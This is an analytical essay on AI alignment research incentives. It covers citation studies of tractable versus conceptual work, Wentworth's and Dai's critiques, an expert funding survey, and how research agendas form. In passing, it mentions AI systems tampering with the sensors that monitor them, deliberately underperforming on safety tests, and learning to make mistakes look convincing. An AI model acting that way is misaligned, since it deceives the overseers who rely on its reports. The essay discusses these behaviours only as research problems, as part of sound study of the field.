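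The benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations and the others 47.8, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but a few very highly cited papers seem to have pulled up the second average. When the researchers compared the papers' ranks, the benchmark papers did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.237, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time). Age may also explain part of the gap in averages. The benchmark papers averaged 36 per cent fewer citations in total but only 17 per cent fewer per day, which suggests that they were newer.

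The results also varied by topic.

| Topic | Benchmarks | Other papers | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 33 | Almost equal in total (20.0 and 19.7), but benchmarks ahead per day |
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 246 | Benchmarks ahead per day |
| Hallucinations | 13 | 103 | Benchmarks behind |

The study included only six benchmarks on prompt injection, so a single popular paper could have determined the result for that topic. A bigger problem is that the study compares two kinds of work that are both easy to test. A new jailbreak is about as easy to test as a benchmark of jailbreaks, so even a large difference between the groups would provide little evidence about conceptual papers.

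Tractable work may gain citations partly because other researchers can build on it quickly. If so, benchmarks with working code should gain citations faster than those without. Benchmarks with code that ran did gain citations significantly faster than those with no accessible code, though teams that release working code may also do better research in other ways, which could explain the difference. The comparison between code that ran and code that didn't was inconclusive, and code quality had no detectable effect on citations.

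### Famous authors and large companies

The strongest association that Chu and colleagues found was between a benchmark's citations and its authors' prominence. They measured prominence by the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The highest h-index among a benchmark's authors had a correlation of 0.73 with the benchmark's citations. One successful paper can raise an h-index by at most one, so the benchmarks' own success can't explain much of this. Prominent researchers may attract attention through their reputation, or they may build better benchmarks.

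There is some evidence that citations track quality among papers by the same person. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had submitted several papers to ICML 2023 to rank them by quality. Between July 2023 and November 2024, the top-ranked papers gained 20 citations on average, twice as many as the lowest-ranked. A researcher's fame can't explain a difference between their own papers, though a more famous co-author on one of them could. Researchers may also promote their favourites more. Still, if tractable alignment papers do gain more citations, part of the reason may be that they are better.

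An author's employer matters too, at least in research on generative AI as a whole. Strauss and colleagues split the credit for joint papers and found that company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Company papers were also more likely to be in the most cited 1 per cent, even after accounting for topic. Chu and colleagues found no significant difference between benchmarks with and without an author from industry, but with 31 papers they could easily have missed one.

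Such averages can depend on very few papers. OpenAI's was 278, but the dataset was missing the roughly 13,000 citations of *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Adding them would raise OpenAI's average to roughly 470. That paper is about a tractable empirical problem, so anyone who ignored its affiliation with OpenAI could attribute citations to tractability that were due to OpenAI's prominence.

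### Safety research and the rest of AI

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, has published citation averages that readers could mistake for support for the hypothesis. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that safety articles published from 2017 to 2022 averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. For articles from 2018 to 2023, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports averages of 28 for safety and 16 for all AI.

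ETO's *ai safety* page now covers 2019 to 2024 and breaks the averages down by country. The table compares some of these averages with ETO's figures for all AI.

| Authors' country | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 |

Safety articles are ahead in all nine countries that appear in both of ETO's lists, so the advantage is probably real. But this doesn't show whether tractable safety papers are cited more than conceptual ones. ETO defines safety very broadly, and the software that picks out the articles makes some mistakes. The most prominent research clusters ETO found in the earlier data included algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data.

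Safety research has also been growing faster than AI research as a whole. From 2019 to 2024, American organizations' output grew by 66 per cent in safety and 35 per cent in AI overall. In China, safety output grew by 365 per cent and AI output by 119 per cent. This growth could give safety papers more citations even if nobody thought they were better than other AI papers.

### How a growing topic raises citations

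Suppose that there are *S* papers on a topic, and researchers then publish *N* new ones, each of which cites *k* of the earlier papers. The new papers contain *kN* citations to the earlier ones. Dividing these among the *S* earlier papers gives:

mean gain = *kN* / *S*

Suppose two topics each have 100 earlier papers, and every new paper cites 10 of the earlier papers on its topic. If one topic gets 400 new papers and the other gets 50, the earlier papers will gain an average of 40 citations each on the first topic and 5 on the second, even if they are equally good. The average doesn't depend on which earlier papers are cited. If all 400 new papers cite the same ten, those ten gain 400 citations each and the other 90 gain none, but the average is still 40.

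The formula leaves out citations from other topics and citations among the new papers. It also treats *k* as fixed, although the number of earlier papers that researchers cite may vary by topic. But it shows how easily growth can look like a preference for one kind of work. In other fields too, papers on fast-growing topics tend to gain more citations than papers on slow-growing ones.

Agent foundations is probably an example of a slow-growing topic. Silva and Oduro found that its share of safety papers at the ten conferences they studied fell from 17.6 per cent in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. The 2020 figure is unstable because there were fewer than 50 safety papers that year. The 2020 percentages are consistent with six agent foundations papers out of 34. Even if there were 1,000 safety papers in 2025, 0.6 per cent would also be six. The number of new agent foundations papers may therefore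 have barely changed while other topics grew rapidly. An older paper on agent foundations would have few new conference papers on the topic to cite it, however good it was.

Whether researchers should correct for a topic's growth depends on whether they want to measure the whole effect of tractability on citations or only the part that doesn't come from growth. Students and companies are more likely to join a field where they expect results, so tractable problems may make a topic grow and thereby bring it more citations. If so, correcting for growth removes part of the effect of tractability.

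Correcting for growth is necessary to test whether readers prefer tractable papers to equally relevant conceptual ones. But the corrected result would mislead a young researcher deciding whether to choose a tractable problem to get more citations, because the researcher benefits from the growth too. A study should report the results with and without the correction.

### A study that could settle the question

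Testing the citation hypothesis first requires a random sample that includes enough conceptual work. The larger study that Navaie is preparing could be a starting point, because it will sample papers at random from several lines of research. But it covers only RLHF, red-teaming and evaluation, interpretability, and robustness, which are all mostly empirical. The sample would also need to include agent foundations and other conceptual research.

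Coders would then record, without seeing citation counts, whether each paper is empirical and whether its problem was tractable when the paper came out. Tractability is hard to judge in hindsight because a problem may look easy only after someone has solved it. The researchers could ask coders to list the tools and data available at the time, and check whether different coders agree on tractability.

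The next step is to match tractable and conceptual papers by year, venue, topic size, author prominence and whether an author worked at an AI company. Ideally, both papers in a pair would also address the same problem. For example, the researchers could pair an experiment on whether language models deceive their users with an argument about why they might. Comparing papers by the same author, as Su and colleagues did, would also help.

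Exact matches will be rare, so the researchers could use a regression to adjust for the remaining differences:

log(expected citations) = *a* + *bT* + *cE* + *d* log(*N*/*S*) + *eH* + *fL* + year and venue terms

*T* is 1 if the problem is tractable and 0 if not, and *E* is 1 if the paper is empirical and 0 if not. *N*/*S* measures the topic's growth, *H* is the highest h-index among the authors before publication, and *L* is 1 if an author worked at an AI company. The regression estimates the other letters from the data. It predicts that an empirical paper on a tractable problem will gain exp(*b* + *c*) times as many citations as an otherwise similar non-empirical paper on a problem that isn't tractable. If *b* were 0.3 and *c* were 0.1, for example, it would gain about 49 per cent more, mostly because the problem is tractable.

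The regression should be designed for counts, because citations are whole numbers and very unevenly distributed. In Su and colleagues' data, the mean was 14.7 citations per paper, but a typical paper gained only about four and the most cited gained 979. In an ordinary regression, a handful of highly cited papers could determine the result. Negative binomial regression is a standard method for counts that allows for this much variation.

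Because citations are so uneven, the study would also need a large sample. By a rough calculation, if citations vary as much as they did in the ICML data, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true advantage of 50 per cent would require about 300 papers in each group. For an advantage of 20 per cent, it would require about 1,500 in each. The two conference counts included only 27 and 37 papers on agent foundations, so a study limited to conferences would probably be far too small.

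Research forums are worth including partly because the conceptual papers that reach conferences may be unusual, since they had to satisfy reviewers who mostly see experiments. But forum posts are hard to compare with papers, because their readers often respond in other posts, which citation databases may not cover. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, a large database of research, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect them from the company's website. A fair study would search the same set of papers and posts for references to both kinds of work, and count a link in a serious research post as a citation.

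### What could still go wrong

Even a matched study could count critical citations as approval. A badly designed benchmark, for example, could become highly cited because many papers expose its flaws. The search engine Semantic Scholar offers a partial remedy, a count of "influential citations". *APRES* (2026), a paper on predicting research impact, used this count to filter out passing mentions. But the filter would probably keep many critical citations, because a paper that refutes another at length engages with it closely. Finding out how common critical citations are would require reading a sample of the passages that cite each paper.

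Starting from highly cited papers, as Smart, Ahmed and colleagues did, makes sense in a study of influential work but would ruin a test of this hypothesis. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tractable papers and 20 of 1,000 conceptual papers receive more than 100 citations, and these highly cited papers average 150 citations in both groups. A study of only the highly cited papers would find no difference in average citations, although tractable papers were five times as likely to become highly cited.

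Researchers may also prefer to cite their own community. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) credits Roytburg and Miller with showing that safety and ethics researchers do this, although Roytburg and Miller's main result is about co-authorship. If experimental researchers mostly cite each other and outnumber the others, their papers will gain more citations even if both groups favour their own work equally. Recording which community each citation comes from would help to distinguish this effect from a shared preference for problems that are easy to test.

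Other researchers may take longer to use a conceptual paper than a benchmark, so the team should repeat the citation count after three, five and ten years, even though the later results would arrive too late to guide today's funding decisions.

Citations are only one kind of reward. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) collected 260 of the most cited papers from three machine learning conferences, and the conferences had selected only 49 of them for oral presentation. That is still more than chance would produce, since conferences choose few papers for these talks. Committees and later readers seem to share some standards but often choose different papers. Tractable work could therefore have an advantage in citations without the same advantage in prizes, grants or jobs.

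### When AI tools affect what researchers study and cite

AI tools may change these incentives. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, including biology, medicine and physics. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of their citation advantage therefore came from publishing more, but individual papers that used AI also gained nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers.

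To measure the range of topics that research covered, Hao and colleagues used a language model to turn each paper into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of papers that used AI were spread 4.63 per cent less widely than samples of papers that didn't. The main explanation they found was that scientists used AI most where data were plentiful. Differences in funding priority or in the original impact of the topics explained almost none of the pattern.

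This fits the idea that researchers gain by working where results come easily, while the field explores less. But the study deliberately left out computer science, and most of its evidence predates large language models. It also compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, which doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. If scientists used AI for extra projects and carried on with their other work, the total range of topics could stay the same or grow.

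AI tools could also influence citations by recommending which papers to cite. In August 2026, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, using 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Eleven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model received 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts, so the models couldn't simply favour famous work.

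The models still favoured the same papers. The most cited tenth received between 23.3 and 30.2 per cent of each model's citations. Random choices would have given the top tenth 15.6 per cent, which is more than a tenth because some papers get more citations than others by chance. Some papers received no citations from a model even though it had been shown each of them about 30 times. The choices of models from different companies were almost as similar as those of models from the same company, so using several models didn't remove the excess concentration. The best mixture kept 55 per cent of it.

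To check whether the models had only recognized the most relevant papers, Alemohammad and colleagues gave eight experts some of the same lists. The experts' combined choices were no more concentrated than chance, but one expert completed 41 of the 53 lists, which weakens this evidence. The experts also only had to select papers, while the models had to write about them, but the models' choices remained concentrated when the researchers asked them only for a list.

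If researchers let such models choose their references, a few papers will receive a larger share of all citations, and authors may learn to write titles and abstracts that make models more likely to cite their papers. The average number of citations per paper won't change as long as researchers cite as many papers as before. The limit of ten citations made a large difference in this experiment. In pilot runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism.

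The experiment covers only one technical topic, so it can't show whether the models favour tractable problems. Researchers could test this by repeating it with equal numbers of conceptual and empirical alignment papers. Adding benchmark scores to some abstracts and removing them from others would then show whether the models respond to the problem being studied or just to the score.

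## Is it a mistake to work mainly on tractable problems?

Some alignment researchers think their colleagues spend far too much time on tractable problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who favours theoretical approaches, compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. Wentworth argues that work on easy problems attracts funding and followers, that newcomers drift towards the same problems, and that the field neglects the hard ones that will decide whether humanity survives advanced AI.

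The argument that working mainly on tractable problems is a mistake has two premises. The factual premise is that most researchers work on problems that are easy but unlikely to be decisive. The causal premise is that selection and a reflex to avoid hard problems led them there, regardless of the work's merits.

### Are most researchers under the streetlight?

Wentworth takes the factual premise as given, explaining that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, and refers sceptics to earlier posts. The topic counts offer some support, since interpretability and alignment training make up about half of the safety papers at leading conferences, and agent foundations only 1 or 2 per cent. But popular topics aren't necessarily easy, and counting papers can't settle the disagreement, which is about whether the easy topics will turn out to matter. Wentworth's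 example of an easy topic is debate, in which AI systems criticize each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. Its supporters see it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, which sounds like one of the hard problems.

A large share of work on easy problems also doesn't show that fewer people work on hard ones. A later review of Wentworth's post repeats the researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor but a few people do good work anyway. If 50 people work on a hard problem and 950 newcomers choose easy ones, the share working on the hard problem falls from 100 to 5 per cent, but the same 50 people still work on it. The newcomers make things worse only if they take money, mentors or attention that the 50 would otherwise have had.

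### Why researchers might end up there

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, a new researcher named Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, realizes she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob, also a new researcher, works on debate, gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and continues with his funders' support.

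This process could change a field quickly. Suppose 100 people start on each kind of problem, and each year 80 per cent of those on easy problems continue, but only 40 per cent of those on hard ones do. After three years, 51 people remain on the easy problems and 6 on the hard ones. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining researchers work on easy problems, although nobody judged those problems more important.

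Wentworth describes a similar selection of ideas at AI companies. A chief executive who wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, consults two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is too difficult to be compatible with a race. The other's views can be stretched to justify racing, so the company adopts a version of them.

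Selection can't explain why newcomers choose easy problems, so Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. In his example, Carol is also studying how to elicit latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that a failure looks like a success. She briefly wonders how to manage without accurate sensors, doesn't see where to begin, and returns to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as that an easier version will bring useful progress, or that her work is for near-term AI systems, which will then help solve the harder problems.

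The selection story is plausible, but Alice and Bob are imaginary. Someone could test the story by recording which problems newcomers start on and following them for several years. The evidence for flinching is weaker. Besides personal experience, Wentworth cites a puzzle-game workshop where participants apparently often added a simplifying assumption and insisted that the puzzle was impossible without it. Wentworth also says that people who flinch will always find some rationalization. This makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher with a good reason to simplify would look just like Carol. Adding an assumption and solving an easier version are standard ways to start on a difficult mathematical problem.

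Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc and letting them form a separate community. He blames the current situation largely on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, saying they recruit science undergraduates who lack the skill to make progress on the hard problems. The reviewer who cited Gao replies that Wentworth is wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in MATS, the fellowship programme. And if funders reward visible results, physicists will face the same pressure as everyone else. Wentworth could answer that people who make real progress on hard problems will have results to show, but funders would have to recognize that progress, and Wentworth himself says it is very hard to measure how much any project improves humanity's chances.

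### When easy work pays off

Even if both premises are true, they don't show that working mainly on tractable problems is a mistake. Wentworth accepts that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* gives a reason to think they often aren't. If alignment requires solving several problems and nobody can solve the hardest, effort spent on the others is wasted unless solving them helps with the hardest one or reveals how tractable it is.

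When an approach requires solving several problems, starting with the hardest can save time. Suppose, for illustration, that an approach requires solving an easy problem, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and a hard one, with a 10 per cent chance, and that each attempt takes a year. The chance of solving both is 9 per cent in either order. Starting with the hard problem takes 1.1 years on average, rather than 1.9, because researchers usually fail at it and can move on to another approach without attempting the easy one.

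If solving the easy problem first raised the chance of solving the hard one from 10 to 20 per cent, starting with the easy problem would give an 18 per cent chance of overall success for 1.9 years of work. That is about 9.5 per cent per year, compared with 8.2 per cent for starting with the hard problem. If the chance of solving the hard problem rose only to 15 per cent, starting with it would still be better.

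The history of AI suggests that working on easier problems can help a great deal with harder ones. Researchers first added a technique called attention to recurrent neural networks, which read text one word at a time. Others then kept attention and removed the recurrence to make the transformer, the design behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. These researchers didn't need to know how to build a chatbot. But they had no deadline, and after each step they could see whether their systems worked better. Alignment researchers may have to solve their problem before someone builds a superhuman system, and a method that works on today's models could fail on that system without warning.

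Lack of feedback is another reason to distrust direct work on the hard problems. Theorists disagree about which problems are central, so many of them are probably mistaken, and without experiments they could spend years on the wrong one. People who train and test real models usually discover their mistakes sooner. This defence of tractable work is weaker for sensor tampering, because a system that tampers with its sensors corrupts the feedback itself. Experiments are a good way to learn about failures that people can detect, but they are much less reliable for failures that an AI system hides.

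Hard problems may also have to become well defined before anyone can solve them. The complaint that nobody understands what happens inside these networks doesn't give researchers a specific task. Unlearning is more specific, since it means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers can propose methods for this and compare them. But a definition may leave out whatever made the problem hard. A team could define honesty as agreement between a model's reports and camera footage, and solve that problem completely, but its method would be useless against a model that had tampered with the camera.

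Work on current AI systems is more valuable if dangerous future systems turn out to be similar to them. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, sharply criticizes "pragmatic" alignment research but concedes that its advocates were right to expect AGI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Ngo thinks AI companies have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamental about intelligence. This makes experiments on language models look more relevant than they did ten years ago. But it doesn't make theory irrelevant, and Ngo now favours agent foundations as a way to align systems built from neural networks.

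Ngo's main complaint is that pragmatic alignment research sped up AI development. By Ngo's account, some OpenAI researchers justified WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, as alignment work because a model that looks things up might be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew billions of dollars into AI. Ngo also points out that human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model with more than 100 times as many parameters. This is good evidence that RLHF made models more useful, but it can't show how long a successful chatbot would have taken without RLHF.

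### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Solving a safety problem could bring dangerous systems closer even if the solution did not make them more capable. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognize it and are therefore unlikely to allow a system's release until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is one they might overlook because it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai accepts that legibility is a matter of degree.

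Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it has solved problem A, which its leaders understand. They haven't noticed problem B, which outside researchers will need three years to solve. If A takes four years, both problems will be solved before the release. If extra researchers solve A in two years, the company will release the system a year before anyone has solved B, so the successful work on A will have left everyone in more danger.

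Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe. Making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution. A project can therefore change from helpful to harmful, because once researchers have made their problem obvious to everyone, solving it may remove the last obstacle to a release while other problems remain hidden.

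Dai's examples of legible problems include stopping a model from helping terrorists build biological weapons. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, since most readers will dismiss an example they don't understand. A follow-up list, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025), includes flaws in particular alignment proposals and dangers from how people and AI systems interact. Dai ends the list by suggesting that it may be more effective to persuade decision-makers that important problems they can't see probably exist.

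Several commenters on Dai's post doubted that leaders wait for solutions even to obvious problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that the argument could be limited to problems that are likely to delay a release. This keeps the argument valid but makes its conclusion much narrower, because many familiar safety problems may not delay anything. Another commenter gave the example of a model specification, the document that describes how a company wants its model to behave. A bad specification probably wouldn't make a company wait, so improving it could make the system safer without bringing its release forward.

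Working on a legible problem can also help with an illegible one. Dai mentions the argument that researchers needed to align current models, using methods such as RLHF, to gain the knowledge and skills for aligning much more capable ones. Dai questions how much the first task helps with the second, and asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. The example with the easy and hard problems depended on the same question, but here the easy work has a downside as well as a benefit.

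One commenter argued that work on a legible problem can slow deployment even when it fails, because if researchers keep breaking every defence against jailbreaks, their results give policymakers a reason for caution. Another suggested that the best time to work on a danger may be just after it becomes legible, when researchers can demonstrate it in experiments. Dai's argument compares equally tractable problems, but a problem that people can demonstrate is usually easier to solve.

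Wentworth, commenting on the same post, was suspicious of Dai's reasoning because it condemns improvements on the grounds that other people will respond badly to them. Wentworth worried instead that solutions to legible problems often make illegible ones worse, with RLHF as the main example. Training a model to give answers that raters like could teach it to make its mistakes look convincing. Researchers can check each method they develop for this kind of harm, which is much easier than predicting how a chief executive will respond to a solved problem.

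Nobody can easily tell who is making progress on illegible problems, and some of these problems are probably neglected because they aren't important. Dai's argument is a good reason to fund some people to investigate them, but not to avoid tractable work in general, because tractable problems can be illegible too. For example, experts rate detecting when a model deliberately underperforms on safety tests as tractable, but a leader who sees only the test scores won't know there is a problem.

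### What experts thought was worth funding

That rating comes from the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which 53 experts answered between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or at non-profit organizations. They rated the importance and tractability of research areas from 1 to 5, covering an average of about five of the 105 areas each. The importance question defined a severe harm as AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of damage. The tractability question was about progress from an extra $10 million over two years.

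O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They ranked only the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. The table shows six of their top 15 areas, followed by three they singled out as important but hard.

| Research area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 3–4 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
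| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 3 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Improving evaluation methods | 14–15 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 8 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
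| Securing the supply chain | 6–7 | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
| Restricting access to models | 4 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The exact order means little. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had given it a 3 instead of a 5, forecasting would have fallen from first place to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues also meant their top 15 to include only areas averaging at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two fall short on tractability.

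They conclude that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory, but the theoretical areas they name at the bottom of the ranking are about general machine learning, such as why very large networks don't just memorize their training data. The experts rated eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice failed to solve, as slightly more important than improving evaluation methods. It ranks far lower only because the experts considered it less tractable. Only eight people rated it, so this is modest evidence, but it fits Wentworth's claim that researchers can recognize a hard problem as important and still have reasons to work on something else.

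An example with invented ratings shows how the score can favour easy problems.

| Problem | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately important and easy | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Vital and hard | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The easy problem scores 15 and the vital one 10, partly because the question covers only two years. Suppose the vital problem needs ten years of steady work, with little to show for the first five. An expert could be confident that the work will succeed and still give it a 2. If the question had been about ten years of funding, the same expert might have given it a 4, which would have raised the problem's score to 20.

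The importance scale has a similar effect because it stops at 5. An expert might strongly agree that solving either of two problems would significantly reduce the risk, even if one would reduce it ten times as much as the other. Multiplying the ratings therefore doesn't measure the expected benefit. A project with a 5 per cent chance of removing 40 per cent of the risk removes more risk on average than one with a 90 per cent chance of removing 1 per cent, but the second could easily get the higher promise score.

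O'Brien and colleagues recognize that their definitions disadvantage slow or expensive research, and they recommend longer, larger programmes for some of the important but hard areas. Many of these areas are in security engineering, where people may know roughly what to do but need more money and time. Wentworth is more concerned with problems that most researchers don't know how to begin solving. A low tractability rating could reflect either kind of difficulty, and a funder would need to know which, because a bigger budget would help much more with the first than with the second.

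The survey's top areas are surprisingly rare in published research. Tests of dangerous capabilities dominate the top of the ranking but made up only about 2 per cent of the safety papers in the three-conference count, and control made up 0.4 per cent. If researchers published on whatever was tractable, we would expect more papers on both. Some of the work may appear outside conferences. O'Brien and colleagues note that AI companies, government institutes and a few independent groups already test for dangerous capabilities, and some of them have good reasons not to publish everything they learn about biological weapons.

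The experts were also judging what an extra $10 million would achieve, which depends on how much work others are already doing. Interpretability could deserve its large share of papers even if new money would achieve more in a neglected topic. One respondent raised the drawback that worries Dai and Ngo, warning that work on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, might also help developers produce them.

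## How do research values turn into research agendas?

If a funder chooses grants using tractability ratings like those of O'Brien and colleagues, tractability becomes a condition for getting money. Researchers who need the money will then look for problems that rate well, even if they would have preferred slower work. A research agenda, meaning the set of problems a group or funder treats as worth working on next, can form this way even if nobody has compared those problems with the alternatives.

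### Who can reward a research value?

Conference reviewers can turn research values into research agendas. The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for theoretical and conceptual work, complain that machine learning conferences over-emphasize short-term capabilities and often don't support research outside conventional computer science. They have a competing venue to promote, but their complaint fits what Sadeghi and colleagues heard in interviews, that reviewers expect comparisons with state-of-the-art models. A doctoral student who needs accepted papers to get a job has good reason to choose an experiment over a conceptual argument.

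Peer review has less influence over researchers who don't need it. Those with secure jobs at companies or non-profits may care more about what colleagues share online than about what reviewers accept. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organization FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts.

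Shared datasets and tools influence which research gets done, without anyone judging it, by making some papers easier to write than others. Once a laboratory has released a large dataset of human preferences, other teams can test a new form of RLHF without hiring any raters, but someone who wants to study what those preferences leave out has to collect new data first. The value the laboratory places on measurable outcomes can therefore affect later work by people who don't share it.

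Grant criteria shape research agendas more directly. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Many safety funders have ties to effective altruism, which favours causes that are tractable as well as important, so their approach includes some preference for tractable problems.

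Fellowships and jobs can spread a research agenda, because a mentor trains several newcomers who may later become mentors themselves. Applications to MATS, a fellowship program, rose about twentyfold in three years. Practical needs may also help explain the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. Interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe told Transformer: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the field's popularity on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes with data.

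AI companies can also discourage research without forbidding it. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. This is one person's account of one company, but if it is accurate, a count of blocked papers would miss most of the effect, because it would leave out the projects researchers never started.

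On research forums, reputation takes the place of peer review. To join the Alignment Forum, people have to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, a larger public forum. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This favours work that current members admire, which may be quite different from what conference reviewers admire. Forum reputation may therefore have sustained some theoretical work that conferences would have discouraged.

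### A community with its own forums, forecasts and prizes

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a study of how these routes work together. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority) have merged into an "epistemic community", which shares moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge. They say four practices sustain it: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a club, reads about superintelligence, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums.

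Each practice could affect a research agenda. Career advisers tell newcomers which problems matter and where to work on them. Forecasts affect how long a project can reasonably take, since someone who expects human-level AI within three years has little reason to start a ten-year project. Papers spread the community's ideas to other researchers. Prize organisers choose the question and the judges, so entrants have to meet the organisers' standard of good work.

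But describing these practices can't show how much they changed what people worked on. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more insular than other fields, many of which also have prizes and close social networks. Most recent safety papers at leading conferences come from outside the established safety organizations, so the community's influence on their authors must be mostly indirect, for example through the methods and topics it made popular.

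Based on the study, Navaie warns of a monoculture in which researchers share so many assumptions that they overlook the same mistakes. The community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and Navaie would add formal requirements to publish research materials and disclose red-teaming results so that outsiders could challenge its claims.

People in the field have defended its informality, though not in direct reply to Ahmed and colleagues. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone you know than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in AI. In 2023, the AI professor David Krueger listed three reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding machine learning venues: they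 already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

The argument from speed is good, especially for research on a model that will be obsolete within a year. But it doesn't address the worry about monoculture, and Krueger's first reason comes close to confirming that worry, because researchers who already work with everyone they want to talk to are unlikely to hear an objection that none of those people has thought of.

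### What 323 events can show

The AI safety field's agenda seems to have moved from foundations and strategy towards technical work. A history of the field published in July 2026 sorts 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 by research direction. The events include major papers, grants and the founding of organizations. "Foundations and strategy", which includes agent foundations, forecasting and philosophical work on global risks, fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60 per cent.

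The number of events in foundations and strategy barely changed, but their share fell because the number of other events grew. The first period contains only nine events, so 67 per cent is six of them. The last contains 82, not counting grants, so 6 per cent is about five. The history's author also warns that the events reflect what the author collected, not how much work people did. The author searched recent years in far more detail than early ones, for which the main sources were retrospectives.

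The history also counts preprints by keyword. Those matching RLHF and related terms rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase, while a broader set of safety preprints grew about elevenfold. Part of the difference comes from the search terms, which included newer vocabulary such as direct preference optimization, a method researchers introduced only in 2023. The history's own explanation is that RLHF became a standard way to train commercial models and stopped being mainly a safety topic. If so, many of the 1,777 papers are by people who want more useful chatbots, and the growth shows how far a method can spread once it serves research values beyond those of its developers.

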